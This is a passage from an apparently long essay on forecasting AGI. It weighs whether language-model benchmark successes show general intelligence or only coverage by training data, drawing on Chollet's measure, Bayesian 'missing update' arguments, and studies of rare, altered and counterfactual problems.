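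Forecasters don't need to resolve this dispute. Two systems that responded identically to every possible input would have the same effects on the world, whatever went on inside them. But nobody can test every input, and a system's internal process determines how it responds to the untested ones. Suppose two models score 95% on a multiplication test that had leaked into their training data. If one stored the products and the other carries out long multiplication, the first will fail on almost any new pair of large numbers.

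### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) distinguishes a system's skill at a task from its intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently it turns priors and experience into new skills. Priors are knowledge the system has before it starts learning the task. Developers can raise a system's skill by supplying priors or more training data. Chollet's example is a hashtable, which stores inputs with their outputs and, given enough examples, can become highly skilled without generalising at all.

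In slightly simplified notation, the formal definition is

$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[w_T\sum_{C}q_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

The average runs over a chosen range of tasks $T$, and $w_T$ is the weight of each task. The sum runs over the courses of training $C$ that bring the system to the required level of skill, and $q_C$ is the probability of each. $P_T$ is the share of the task's solution that the system had at the start, and $E_{T,C}$ measures how much relevant information it received during training. $G_{T,C}$ is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution left unexplained by the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. Chollet measures these shares by algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

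Suppose programs A and B become equally good at arithmetic in an invented number system. A started with 0.1 of the solution and received another 0.2 from examples, and its generalisation difficulty was 0.6. Leaving out the weights and probabilities, A scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. B started with 0.5 of the solution and received another 0.45 from examples. Because B's richer examples left less to work out, its generalisation difficulty was 0.19, and it scores 0.19 ÷ 0.95 = 0.2. The extra data lowered B's score in two ways, by increasing the experience in the denominator and by reducing the generalisation difficulty in the numerator.

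On this definition, a language model's skill at a task is weak evidence of its intelligence until one knows how much the data supplied. It makes little difference whether pretraining counts as the model's priors or as its experience, because the formula adds them together. The November 2025 essay gives an example from the game StarCraft II. DeepMind's program AlphaStar first imitated human games, then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top league. Human professionals need at most 23 years, on a deliberately generous estimate, so they learn more than 2,500 times faster. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because it ignores the priors they bring to the game, such as vision and experience of everyday objects.

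ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests based on Chollet's ideas, has turned the definition into a standard for AGI. To meet it, a system must learn as efficiently as people do and cope with problems that its developers did not anticipate, since developers who foresee a problem can build in the solution. The imaginary company's model, trained on a dataset assembled for each occupation, would fail this standard however many jobs it could do.

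The definition is hard to apply because no general method can calculate algorithmic complexity. Nobody can work out a real model's exact score, so tests have to approximate it. The definition may also leave out part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. And even a very inefficient learner might be enough for mass automation if its developers can afford the data.

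### Two technical meanings of coverage

Researchers use "coverage" to mean both what a set of training examples determines and what a trained model is likely to produce, and these two meanings are easy to confuse.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, use it for the examples. Imagine a bakery that sets its prices by a hidden rule: the flour and the fat determine a dough code, and the code and the topping determine the price. The training data contains these prices:

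- rye, butter and seeds: 4
- wheat, oil and seeds: 4
- rye, butter and salt: 5

Rye with butter and wheat with oil cost the same in the one case where both have the same topping. If these two pairs are interchangeable, the price of 5 for rye, butter and salt should also hold for wheat, oil and salt, which is not in the data. Coverage is the set of inputs that a learner can reach from the training examples by making such substitutions. Oats with butter are outside the coverage because the examples do not determine their price.

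A single match could be a coincidence, so Chang and colleagues also count the shared contexts that support each substitution, a number they call $k$. If rye with butter and wheat with oil cost the same with ten different toppings, substituting one for the other is much safer. They trained small models, which learned well-supported combinations faster and more reliably, and did no better than chance on combinations outside the coverage.

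A learner may still succeed on cases outside the coverage. Chang and colleagues used random rules to remove other ways to succeed, but they describe two that real tasks often allow. A learner might learn a property that holds everywhere, for example that the order of two ingredients never matters. Or it might reuse an operation in a new position, as someone who can add two numbers can add a third to the result.

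Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, apply the word to the trained model. They ask how much probability it gives to good answers, because developers can let a model try many times and keep the best attempt. A model that finds the right answer once in a thousand attempts will find it at least once in a thousand tries about 63% of the time. If the probability is one in a trillion, more attempts are no practical help. Their measure is

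$$\operatorname{Cov}_N=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ a source of good answers and $\hat\pi$ the model. It is the proportion of those answers that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than the source does, so a low value is good. If the source gives a certain solution with probability 0.2 and the model with probability 0.001, the ratio is 200. That solution counts as missing when $N$ is 100 but not when $N$ is 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that a good result on this measure is both necessary and sufficient for picking the best of $N$ attempts to work.

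In practice, researchers often measure this kind of coverage by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, estimate it for a problem with $c$ correct answers in $n$ attempts as

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If a model answers correctly in two of ten attempts, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@5 is 78%. Further training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large $k$, because the model comes to use fewer ways of solving a problem. This training doesn't change the pretraining examples, so their coverage in Chang's sense stays the same.

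The two kinds of coverage can also differ in the other direction, when a model has a high pass@k on a question that its training data doesn't answer. Suppose the price of an oat loaf could be any of 50 numbers and the training data doesn't determine which. A model that guesses evenly has a 2% chance of being right on each try, so its pass@200 is 98%. By that measure the model covers the answer almost perfectly, although it is only guessing. A high pass@k is therefore weak evidence that the data contained a solution, at least where guessing is easy. It is much better evidence when a correct answer requires a long proof that a model would almost never produce by luck.

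### What each step predicts

*A Bear Case*, an essay by Thane Ruthenis from March 2025, describes a model as competent only at problems whose solutions are in its training data and at a small range of problems close to each one. Ruthenis allows for some generalisation, but thinks that people overestimate it because they have a poor idea of what the data contains. That may often be true, since a training set can contain 15 trillion tokens, far more than anyone can read. But if someone gives this explanation after every success, no result could contradict it, and it can't help a forecaster predict what models will do next.

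To avoid this, a critic has to name a step on the scale before the test. Each one then makes a prediction:

| If the ability depends on | The model should succeed on | It should fail on |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim answers | Questions that are in the data | The same questions with one number changed |
| Near-duplicates | Reworded questions | Changed numbers, often by giving the old answer |
| A familiar procedure | The same kind of problem with any numbers | Problems that need an extra or altered step |
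| Combining covered parts | Unseen combinations of common parts | Problems with one uncovered part, however simple |
| Deduction | Whatever known facts settle, though less often as the derivation gets longer | Questions that known facts leave open |
| Induction | Hidden rules that it has the concepts to state | Rules that need a concept missing from the data |
| Forming new concepts | Tasks that need an idea its developers removed from the data | No particular kind of task because of gaps in the data |

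The predictions become weaker further down the table. One model that reliably multiplies unfamiliar ten-digit numbers refutes the claim that "models only reproduce near-duplicates", but nearly any success in mathematics is compatible with the claim that "models only deduce what follows from human knowledge". A critic who moves from the first claim to the second has conceded a lot, even if both can be summarized as "it was in the data".

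Some critics have made claims that could be proved wrong. The November 2025 essay asked why language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems, so that claim no longer holds. A defender of the essay could reply that the proofs follow from known axioms, but would then need a new prediction, perhaps that models will not introduce definitions that mathematicians find useful. Ruthenis expected models to fall short of solving mathematics, and wrote in advance that if they did solve it, the other predictions in Ruthenis's essay might be invalid.

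Forecasters should also make predictions. Demski's several explanations for models' mistakes on unfamiliar problems can make almost any failure look temporary, but each becomes testable once a forecaster commits to it. If models fail because they are too small, larger models trained on the same data should fail less on the unfamiliar problems. If they fail because they have a habit of pleasing the user, training them to admit uncertainty should reduce the failures without any new examples of the task.

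## Inferring general intelligence from performance

A person who can explain category theory clearly can usually do much more with it. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen describes such a person as having an "intuitive physics" of the mathematical objects. They can recognise a structure in an unfamiliar setting, add or remove a property, and have some sense of what would still be true. So a few good sentences from a person are strong evidence of many untested skills.

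Benson-Tilsen thinks this inference fails for language models because their developers optimise them for short, easily scored tasks with many examples, such as explaining textbook mathematics. Benson-Tilsen regards long, hard-to-score work, such as spending months reworking a concept until it fits a new problem, as a better sign of understanding.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), also by Benson-Tilsen, extends the point to reading in general, arguing that readers should treat even identical texts differently if quite different thinking produced them. This is true for forecasters, who need to predict what the author will be able to do next, but it can't be true for every purpose, since a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it.

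### Why exams work on people

An exam asks only a few of the possible questions about a subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few are enough to test people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and they do it consistently. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it that way and write every haiku that way, so one question exposes the mistake.

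To make this precise, let $f^*(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is a correct use of the concept and 0 if it is not, and let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ for which

$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

Anyone who answers the whole keystone correctly therefore has the concept, provided their interpretation is in $\mathcal{F}_h$. But a model might have an interpretation that no person would have, and answer the keystone correctly while getting other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the façades known as Potemkin villages.

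In a test of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, seven models from 2024 and early 2025 gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for an example and 40% of those that asked for an edit. When asked whether something was an example of a concept, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

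The comparison with people is the weak part of this study. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples, without a human control group, that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. Yet many people can define a sonnet but couldn't write one. The models tested are also old, so their failure rates are mostly of historical interest. Neither problem undermines the argument about exams, which requires only that models can be wrong in ways that people are not.

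A model may also have effectively "seen the exam" in training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that its score then does not show what the same score would show about a person taking the exam for the first time. How much this matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions will probably score about 95% on another sample from the same source, however it acquired the skill. Concluding that it understands biology takes more evidence, and concluding that it is generally intelligent takes more still. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that, in general, the more abstract the inference from a score, the stronger the conditions that have to hold.

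*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that Llama-3-70B, a model from 2024, scored 93.0% on a difficult test of school science, but that the models in the study had difficulty with tasks in constructed languages. The paper still presents those tasks as evidence that models can abstract over meaning. It attributes the gap in scores to benchmarks that measure reasoning less well than people assume.

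### The missing update

When a model does something impressive, observers conclude that its developers have built something surprisingly general. In a 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen accepts that conclusion but says observers usually leave out a second one, that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought. Benson-Tilsen calls this second conclusion the missing update.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how large each change should be. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that a model has a general mechanism, meaning one that also works on problems its training data does not cover. Then

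$$P(G\mid\text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid G)\,P(G)}{P(\text{pass}\mid G)\,P(G)+P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not }G)\,P(\text{not }G)}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.10 to $G$, the hypothesis that a model has the mechanism, and expects a model with it to pass an exam 90% of the time. If models without the mechanism pass only 1% of the time, a pass raises the probability of $G$ to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.009) = 0.91. But if the training data covers the exam well enough for them to pass 60% of the time, a pass raises it only to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.54) = 0.14. Examiners who test people can usually assume that those without the mechanism pass at a rate close to 1%, but it is a mistake to assume the same of a model trained on the textbook and thousands of solved exercises.

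In practice, the observer is also unsure what the exam requires. Suppose the observer assigns 80% probability to the exam requiring a general mechanism, in which case models without one pass 1% of the time, and 20% to coverage being enough, in which case they pass 60% of the time. A pass then raises the probability of $G$ from 0.10 to 0.44. It also lowers the probability that the exam requires a general mechanism from 0.80 to 0.39, which is the missing update. An observer who was certain that the exam required the mechanism would have raised the probability of $G$ to 0.91.

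A success is much better evidence when the training data doesn't cover the task. Suppose the probability of $G$ is 0.14, and the model then passes a task that models with the mechanism pass 90% of the time and models without it pass only 2% of the time. The result multiplies the odds on $G$ by 0.90 ÷ 0.02 = 45, raising them from 1 to 6 to 7.5 to 1, a probability of 0.88. So the lack of an update from tasks the training data covers is no reason to dismiss everything a model does, and an observer can look for successes on tasks it doesn't cover.

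Some people have changed their minds in this way. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked for several weeks on an open problem when Claude Opus 4.6 solved it. In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, Knuth called this a dramatic advance in "creative problem solving" and expected that he would have to revise an earlier opinion of generative AI. The training data is very unlikely to have contained the solution, since Knuth was still looking for it, though it may well have contained the parts.

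The 2024 essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* suggested that models' apparent reasoning might consist of simple extensions of examples they had seen. It cited, among other evidence, models' failure at block-stacking puzzles when researchers disguised the wording. A few months later, OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on the disguised puzzles, and a note added to the essay described this as significant evidence for general reasoning.

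### When several successes count as one

Multiplying the odds for each new success assumes that the results are independent given the hypothesis. That is, it assumes that if we knew whether the model had a general mechanism, its result on one task would not help us predict its result on another.

Training data can easily make this assumption false. In the example, passing a covered exam multiplies the odds of $G$ by 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5, so ten passes on independent exams would raise the probability of $G$ from 0.10 to 0.87. But if the same textbooks cover all ten exams, a model that passes one may be certain to pass the rest. The ten passes are then no more evidence than one, and the probability rises only to 0.14.

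*The AI Progress Paradox*, written when GPT-4 was new, illustrates this point with tennis. Winning all four major tournaments is very impressive, but nobody expects the player who does it to start winning cycling races. According to the essay, AI's successes at the time, such as passing the bar exam and summarising documents, fit the same pattern, because all were tasks that a suitable person could do in a few minutes without any background on the particular job. The best models can now do more than that, including software tasks that take a person a week. But a long list of results can still contain fewer separate pieces of evidence than it appears to.

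The calculation also assumes that the observer knows which tasks the data covers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the data covered the supposedly uncovered task. Models without the mechanism would then pass it 13.6% of the time instead of 2%, and the final probability would be 0.52 instead of 0.88. This much doubt is common because most companies keep their training data secret.

### Learning from other people's work

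People learn from other people's work too. Nearly all mathematicians learned category theory from books and teachers, and nobody says that they therefore don't understand it. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) similarly observes that children learn much of their reasoning by imitating others, rather than working from first principles. It argues that language models have done something comparable, although their reasoning remains brittle where it would need understanding.

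In the 2025 dialogue, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen answers this by saying that people rebuild most of the ideas they learn, as children do with the idea of a chair, while language models copy them. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply to a model. Its training data contains thousands of descriptions of almost any idea a child could work out alone, so when the model uses the idea correctly, an observer can't tell from the answer whether it rebuilt the idea or copied it. Benson-Tilsen's main reason for saying that models copy is that they need far more data than people to reach the same point. That is good evidence that models learn less efficiently, but a model that learns inefficiently can still end up with the idea.

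A model may also have acquired a general mechanism from its training data. A student who learned long multiplication from a teacher's examples can still multiply. Explaining a model's success by its training data is therefore an alternative to crediting it with a general mechanism only if the explanation is that the data let the model pass without one.

Rich data on a subject makes it easier for a model to pass without a general mechanism, but it may also make it more likely that training produced one. Suppose the data raises the pass rate without the mechanism to 60%, as before, and also raises the initial probability of $G$ from 0.10 to 0.30. After a pass, the probability of $G$ is then 0.39, compared with 0.14 if the initial probability had stayed at 0.10. An observer who learns that a model was trained on a great deal of category theory should therefore treat a pass as weaker evidence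 of a general mechanism, but need not think the model less likely to have one. To find out whether the data produced a general mechanism or only a way to pass without one, researchers have to test the model on unfamiliar tasks, alter the training data, or examine the mechanisms inside the model.

### Explaining away a trend

Forecasts usually rest on a series of successes, and the same reasoning applies to the series. Demski compared the growth of AI to water that has been rising exponentially behind a dam for years and is now several feet deep. It is reasonable to worry that the water will soon overflow, even if nobody knows the dam's exact height.

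Benson-Tilsen replied that another dam upstream had just opened completely. Its water, which stands for what models have learned from human writing, explains the recent rise, and that dam can't open any further. Other dams might open later, but nobody knows how many there are or when they will open.

Demski thought that much of the progress from the first breakthrough was still to come, and that it might lead to a second. Even a model with no creativity could search all published research on AI, combine the ideas and write the code, which might speed up the field enormously.

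Since that exchange in 2025, the time horizons METR measures have kept growing quickly, and much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning. So human writing was not the only source of the rise, or at least it was further from exhausted than Benson-Tilsen supposed. But the argument also applies to each new source. Companies now pay for practice tasks with automatic checks, and forecasters have to ask how long that supply can keep growing.

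### The argument from missing ideas

The missing update only weakens the evidence that AGI is near. Benson-Tilsen also has a positive reason to expect it to be further off:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. Computers don't contain those ideas by default, just as a heap of steel is not a bridge.
3. There is no strong evidence that AI researchers already have all or most of them.
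4. A forecaster should therefore be quite uncertain, which means spreading the probability of AGI over a long period.

The ideas Benson-Tilsen has in mind are on the scale of probability distributions, universal computation or gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's parameters in training. Evolution found the ideas behind human intelligence through a vast search with very rich feedback. A genetic change that slightly alters how the brain works can spread if it makes people more successful over twenty years, whether it affects thoughts that last half a second or projects that last five years. AI developers get most of their feedback from short tasks and small trial runs. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects their models to have most of their strength in tasks that are quick and easy to score, and Demski agreed.

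One objection is that researchers don't have to think of the ideas themselves, because a large enough neural network could represent them and training might find them. Benson-Tilsen replies that training has to lead to a suitable network, so it isn't enough for one to exist among all the possible networks. Demski accepts this and adds that the training data has to reward that network.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that the training data records how mathematicians think, since published proofs leave out the thinking that led to them. A few mathematicians, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how they and their colleagues think, but even they could describe only the part they were aware of. Benson-Tilsen thinks that writing down the rest would take centuries.

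A model may not need such a record when a program can check the result. Demski expected that a model trained to prove harder and harder theorems would eventually have to invent new abstractions in its chain of thought, because memorising would no longer be enough.

Demski accepted the first two steps of the argument with reservations. Demski expected the missing ideas to be easier to find than Benson-Tilsen did, and pointed out that heaps of steel do become bridges where people are trying to build them. They disagreed mainly over the third step. Demski can talk to a computer much as with a person, which looks like strong evidence that researchers have many of the right ideas. Benson-Tilsen can set that evidence aside only by appealing to the missing update. The argument from missing ideas therefore depends on the missing update, and every success that coverage can't explain weakens it.

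Language models surprised Demski, who in 2016 had expected that a machine able to converse this well would also have much more "actual understanding". One lesson, the missing update, is that conversation requires less understanding than people supposed. Another is that new technologies start out crude, as the first aeroplanes did, and the rest of what people expected comes later. Demski gave weight to both lessons, and partly for this reason had both a short forecast and a long one.

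### Partial creativity and excused failures

In the calculations, a model either has a general mechanism or lacks one, but neither side believes this. Demski called the models of 2025 "a little bit creative" and distinguished several kinds of creativity. Demski thought the models could combine familiar concepts in new ways to a limited extent, and expected this to improve as they grew. Demski was less sure whether they could form new concepts while working on an unfamiliar subject, and expected progress there to depend more on new methods. Benson-Tilsen granted that a trained model has "a tiny but nonzero amount of fairly fluid intelligence". The two therefore disagree about how much of this ability models have and how quickly it will grow, and a single success can't settle that.

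Failures are also open to interpretation. Demski attributed many of them to a model's size or to habits acquired in training, which would make them weaker evidence against $G$. For example, the model whose probability of $G$ was 0.14 might fail the uncovered task. If a model with a general mechanism would succeed 90% of the time, then by Bayes' rule the failure lowers the probability of $G$ to 0.02. If small size and bad habits would reduce that success rate to 30%, the failure lowers the probability only to 0.11.

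Accepting that excuse weakens the evidence from a success, which would then raise the probability to 0.71 instead of 0.88. Forecasters can't treat failures as uninformative and successes as decisive unless they expected the model to succeed nearly always.

### The goalposts dispute

Forecasters often accuse critics of moving the goalposts, which means naming a task as the test of intelligence and replacing it once a model has passed. The accusation has some historical basis. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* says that, as late as 2020, some in the field argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Demski worried that the word "creative" would similarly come to mean whatever models could not yet do.

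Chess is the critics' best precedent. *The AI Progress Paradox* explains that in the early days of computing, people assumed a machine would have to think to play chess, because the only known chess players were people. Then programmers wrote good chess programs that mostly searched through possible moves, which showed that playing chess doesn't require general intelligence. The essay argues that GPT-4's high score on a school biology exam likewise required only shallow reasoning and enormous knowledge.

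Chess programs differ from language models in two ways. Their programmers knew how they worked, so they could see that the method would not extend to other subjects. Nobody can read a language model's method off its parameters like this, so critics have to infer that it is shallow. Chess programs could also only play chess, while one language model can translate, write software and explain category theory. Demski thought the gap in generality between language models and all earlier AI systems was extremely large. Chess programs show that a task can require less general intelligence than people think, but they don't show that this is true of so many tasks at once.

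*The AI Progress Paradox* also compares AGI to self-driving cars, where new difficulties appeared only as engineers solved earlier ones. Sixteen years after a promising contest in 2007, the cars were still getting into trouble, and one had stopped in wet concrete. Driverless cars have since come into everyday use, though unusual situations still cause problems. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week, but California had just barred them from freeways because several had driven into a construction closure.

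Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, defends revising the criteria for AGI. If shown Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, Patel would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It could not, and Patel concluded that intelligence and work involve more than they had seemed to. Patel now defines AGI as the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and uses AI companies' revenue to judge how far away it is. An advantage of this measure is that it doesn't require knowing what was in the training data. Revenue may understate what models can do if businesses are slow to adopt them, but Patel rejects slow adoption as an explanation for low revenue, because businesses quickly find uses for skilled new hires.

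Much of the dispute comes from confusing a change in beliefs about which tasks require general intelligence with a change in the definition of AGI. Someone who used to think that passing a biology exam required general intelligence can drop that belief without changing their definition. This is the missing update, and it is an ordinary response to evidence. Changing the definition is different, because a forecast made under the old one may have been correct. If a forecaster had predicted a machine that outperforms people at most paid work, and such a machine arrived, the prediction would be correct even if critics then asked for a machine that originates its own concepts.

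Patel also expects to revise the definition again. Patel predicts that by 2030 companies will have made significant progress on letting models learn from experience, and that AGI will turn out to need several further things. Someone who expects to discover more obstacles should allow for them in today's forecast, even without knowing what they are.

Critics can answer the accusation by setting the goalposts before the shot. In the 2025 dialogue, Benson-Tilsen predicted that language models probably would not, in the next few years, come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own. Benson-Tilsen also doubted that they would do insightful science unaided, or match the models of the time after training on 300 times less data. (Benson-Tilsen later thought that the number should have been 1,000 or 3,000, which makes the prediction safer.)

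Benson-Tilsen resisted turning such claims into benchmarks, because benchmarks need short tasks with a clear measure of success, and such tasks provide the least evidence about general intelligence. If critics also rejected all other evidence, forecasters could not prove them wrong. But mathematicians can test the prediction about mathematical concepts without a benchmark, because they will know whether they have started using a model's definitions in their work.

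## Accuracy on common, rare and altered problems

If a model succeeds because its training data covered a task, it should do worse on an equally difficult task that the data covers less well. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model by comparing its accuracy on common and rare cases of a task, or on familiar problems and altered versions of them. Early studies found large drops in accuracy, and critics still cite them. Newer models have closed some of these gaps, and the remaining gaps have more than one possible explanation.

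### Frequent numbers and likely answers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether a model is better at arithmetic with numbers it has seen more often. Their main subject was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters whose training data, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public. They counted how often each whole number appears in the Pile, then asked GPT-J to multiply and add numbers below 100 and numbers up to 50. Their measure was

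$$\Delta=\text{Acc}_{\text{top }10\%}-\text{Acc}_{\text{bottom }10\%}$$

which is the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth. With two worked examples in the prompt, the gap was 77.6 points for multiplication and 16.8 for addition. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, GPT-J must have got at most 22.4% of the multiplications right for the rarest numbers. Even those numbers appear in the Pile millions of times.

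Frequent numbers may also be easier to work with. People often write 10 and 20, for example, which are easy to multiply by. Razeghi and colleagues accept that their study may contain such confounders and do not claim that frequency causes higher accuracy. Still, GPT-J's accuracy on 23 and 24 differed by more than 20 points, though 24 is hardly easier to multiply. The gap disappeared on the simplest task, converting decades to years by adding a zero, where GPT-J got every conversion right after 16 examples.

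McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted frequency effects from the way developers train language models. A model trained to predict text should favour answers that are likely as text, even when a task has only one right answer. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

Suppose a model is decoding a cipher imperfectly, and the coded letters seem to fit the right word nine times better than a wrong one. If the wrong word is 20 times more common in such sentences, the model will favor it by 20 to 9. A perfect decoder would rule out the wrong word however common it was.

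McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site, but only 13% when it was a jumble of unlikely words, although the rule was the same. Both models did much worse with a shift of 2 than with a shift of 13, which people use online to hide spoilers and which is about 60 times more common on the internet. GPT-4's wrong answers could be fluent. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

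For most of these tests, McCoy and colleagues asked for the answer without prompting the models to reason step by step. This is a fair way to test their claim that rare tasks are harder for models than common ones, though it would not be a fair way to test the stronger claim, which they did not make, that models can't do rare tasks.

### The same sum in base 9

To add 27 and 35 in base 10, you first add 7 and 5. The result is twelve, which is one ten and two, so you write 2 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 62. In base 9, the left-hand column counts nines. Twelve is one nine and three, so you write 3 and carry 1, and the answer is 63. The procedure differs only in the number at which you carry. A model that has learned addition as a general procedure should get both sums right, while a model that relies on having seen base-10 sums will probably answer 62 both times.

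Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 a thousand two-digit sums in each of five bases. When they asked it to think step by step, it got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. When they didn't, the scores were 100% and 23.4%. In a separate check, GPT-4 gave the next whole number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time, so it mostly understood what the base meant. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer.

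Wu and colleagues found similar drops on other tasks. For example, GPT-4's accuracy at predicting what a program would do fell from 73.5% to 24.8% when they told it that the language was identical to Python except that it numbered list items from 1 instead of 0.

They also showed GPT-4 some worked examples before asking for the sums, with these results (percentage correct):

| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
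|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

Base 9 has 72 two-digit numbers, which make 5,184 possible sums, so 16 examples can't supply the answers. GPT-4 must either have had most of the procedure already or have learned it from the examples. Both count as generalisation, although GPT-4 still scored 11.5 points higher in the familiar base. Wu and colleagues similarly concluded that a model can do some reasoning and some reciting.

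### School problems with new details

The best-known altered test is based on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into templates and produced 50 versions of each. A template for the baker's problem would keep the multiplication and the subtraction but change the baker's goods and the numbers. This can reveal contamination, because leaked answers no longer match the altered problems.

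Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original questions than on most sets of new versions. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. Even if contamination explains the whole drop, Gemma still solved 79% of the new versions without leaked answers. GPT-4o, a stronger model, went from 95.0% to 94.9%, which is good evidence that it did not depend on verbatim answers or near-duplicates for these problems. It could still have applied a familiar procedure to new values, because the templates leave the procedure unchanged.

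Several of the drops may be noise. OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 96.0% to 92.7%, but the first score comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of about two points. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original scores as exact when they calculated statistical significance. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that both scores are estimates, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant on Ivanova's assumptions. Scores fell for 21 models, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent drops would be, because the models all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, most models would score lower on the new versions.

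Noise cannot explain the errors models made when Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant detail to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and the open model Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across such problems, GPT-4o scored 63.1%, o1-preview 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, 18.0%. Showing models eight worked versions of the same question without the irrelevant detail generally did not help.

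Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models match problems to solution steps seen in training and do not reason formally. A different explanation is that school problems rarely include unnecessary numbers, so the models learned to use every number given. Under either explanation, the habit of using irrelevant numbers comes from the training data. But under the second, a model might have a sound procedure for the arithmetic and a bad rule for choosing which facts to use.

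### What later models score

Reasoning models have closed the gap on several of the original tests. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their experiments with o1-preview. Earlier models had been much better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, but o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9% on the two tasks. It was also about equally good at sorting words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, with near-perfect scores on both. When McCoy and colleagues made the sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", the model did substantially better on ordinary alphabetical order.

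On the cipher, o1-preview was far more accurate than GPT-4, but it still did better when the answer was likely. Its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, a gap of 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. It also wrote longer chains of thought when the answer was unlikely. These results are from 2024 and don't show whether the strongest models of 2026 have the same weakness.

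Irrelevant details now cause much less trouble. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, each in graded amounts. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the text contained distracting material. Stronger models also coped with most changes of format and wording. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning was enough for reliable arithmetic on school problems, and that having the model write a program to calculate the answer was the method least robust to altered problems. If the model misreads a problem when turning it into code, the answer will be wrong even if the program runs correctly. This suggests that the remaining errors are mostly in reading the problem.

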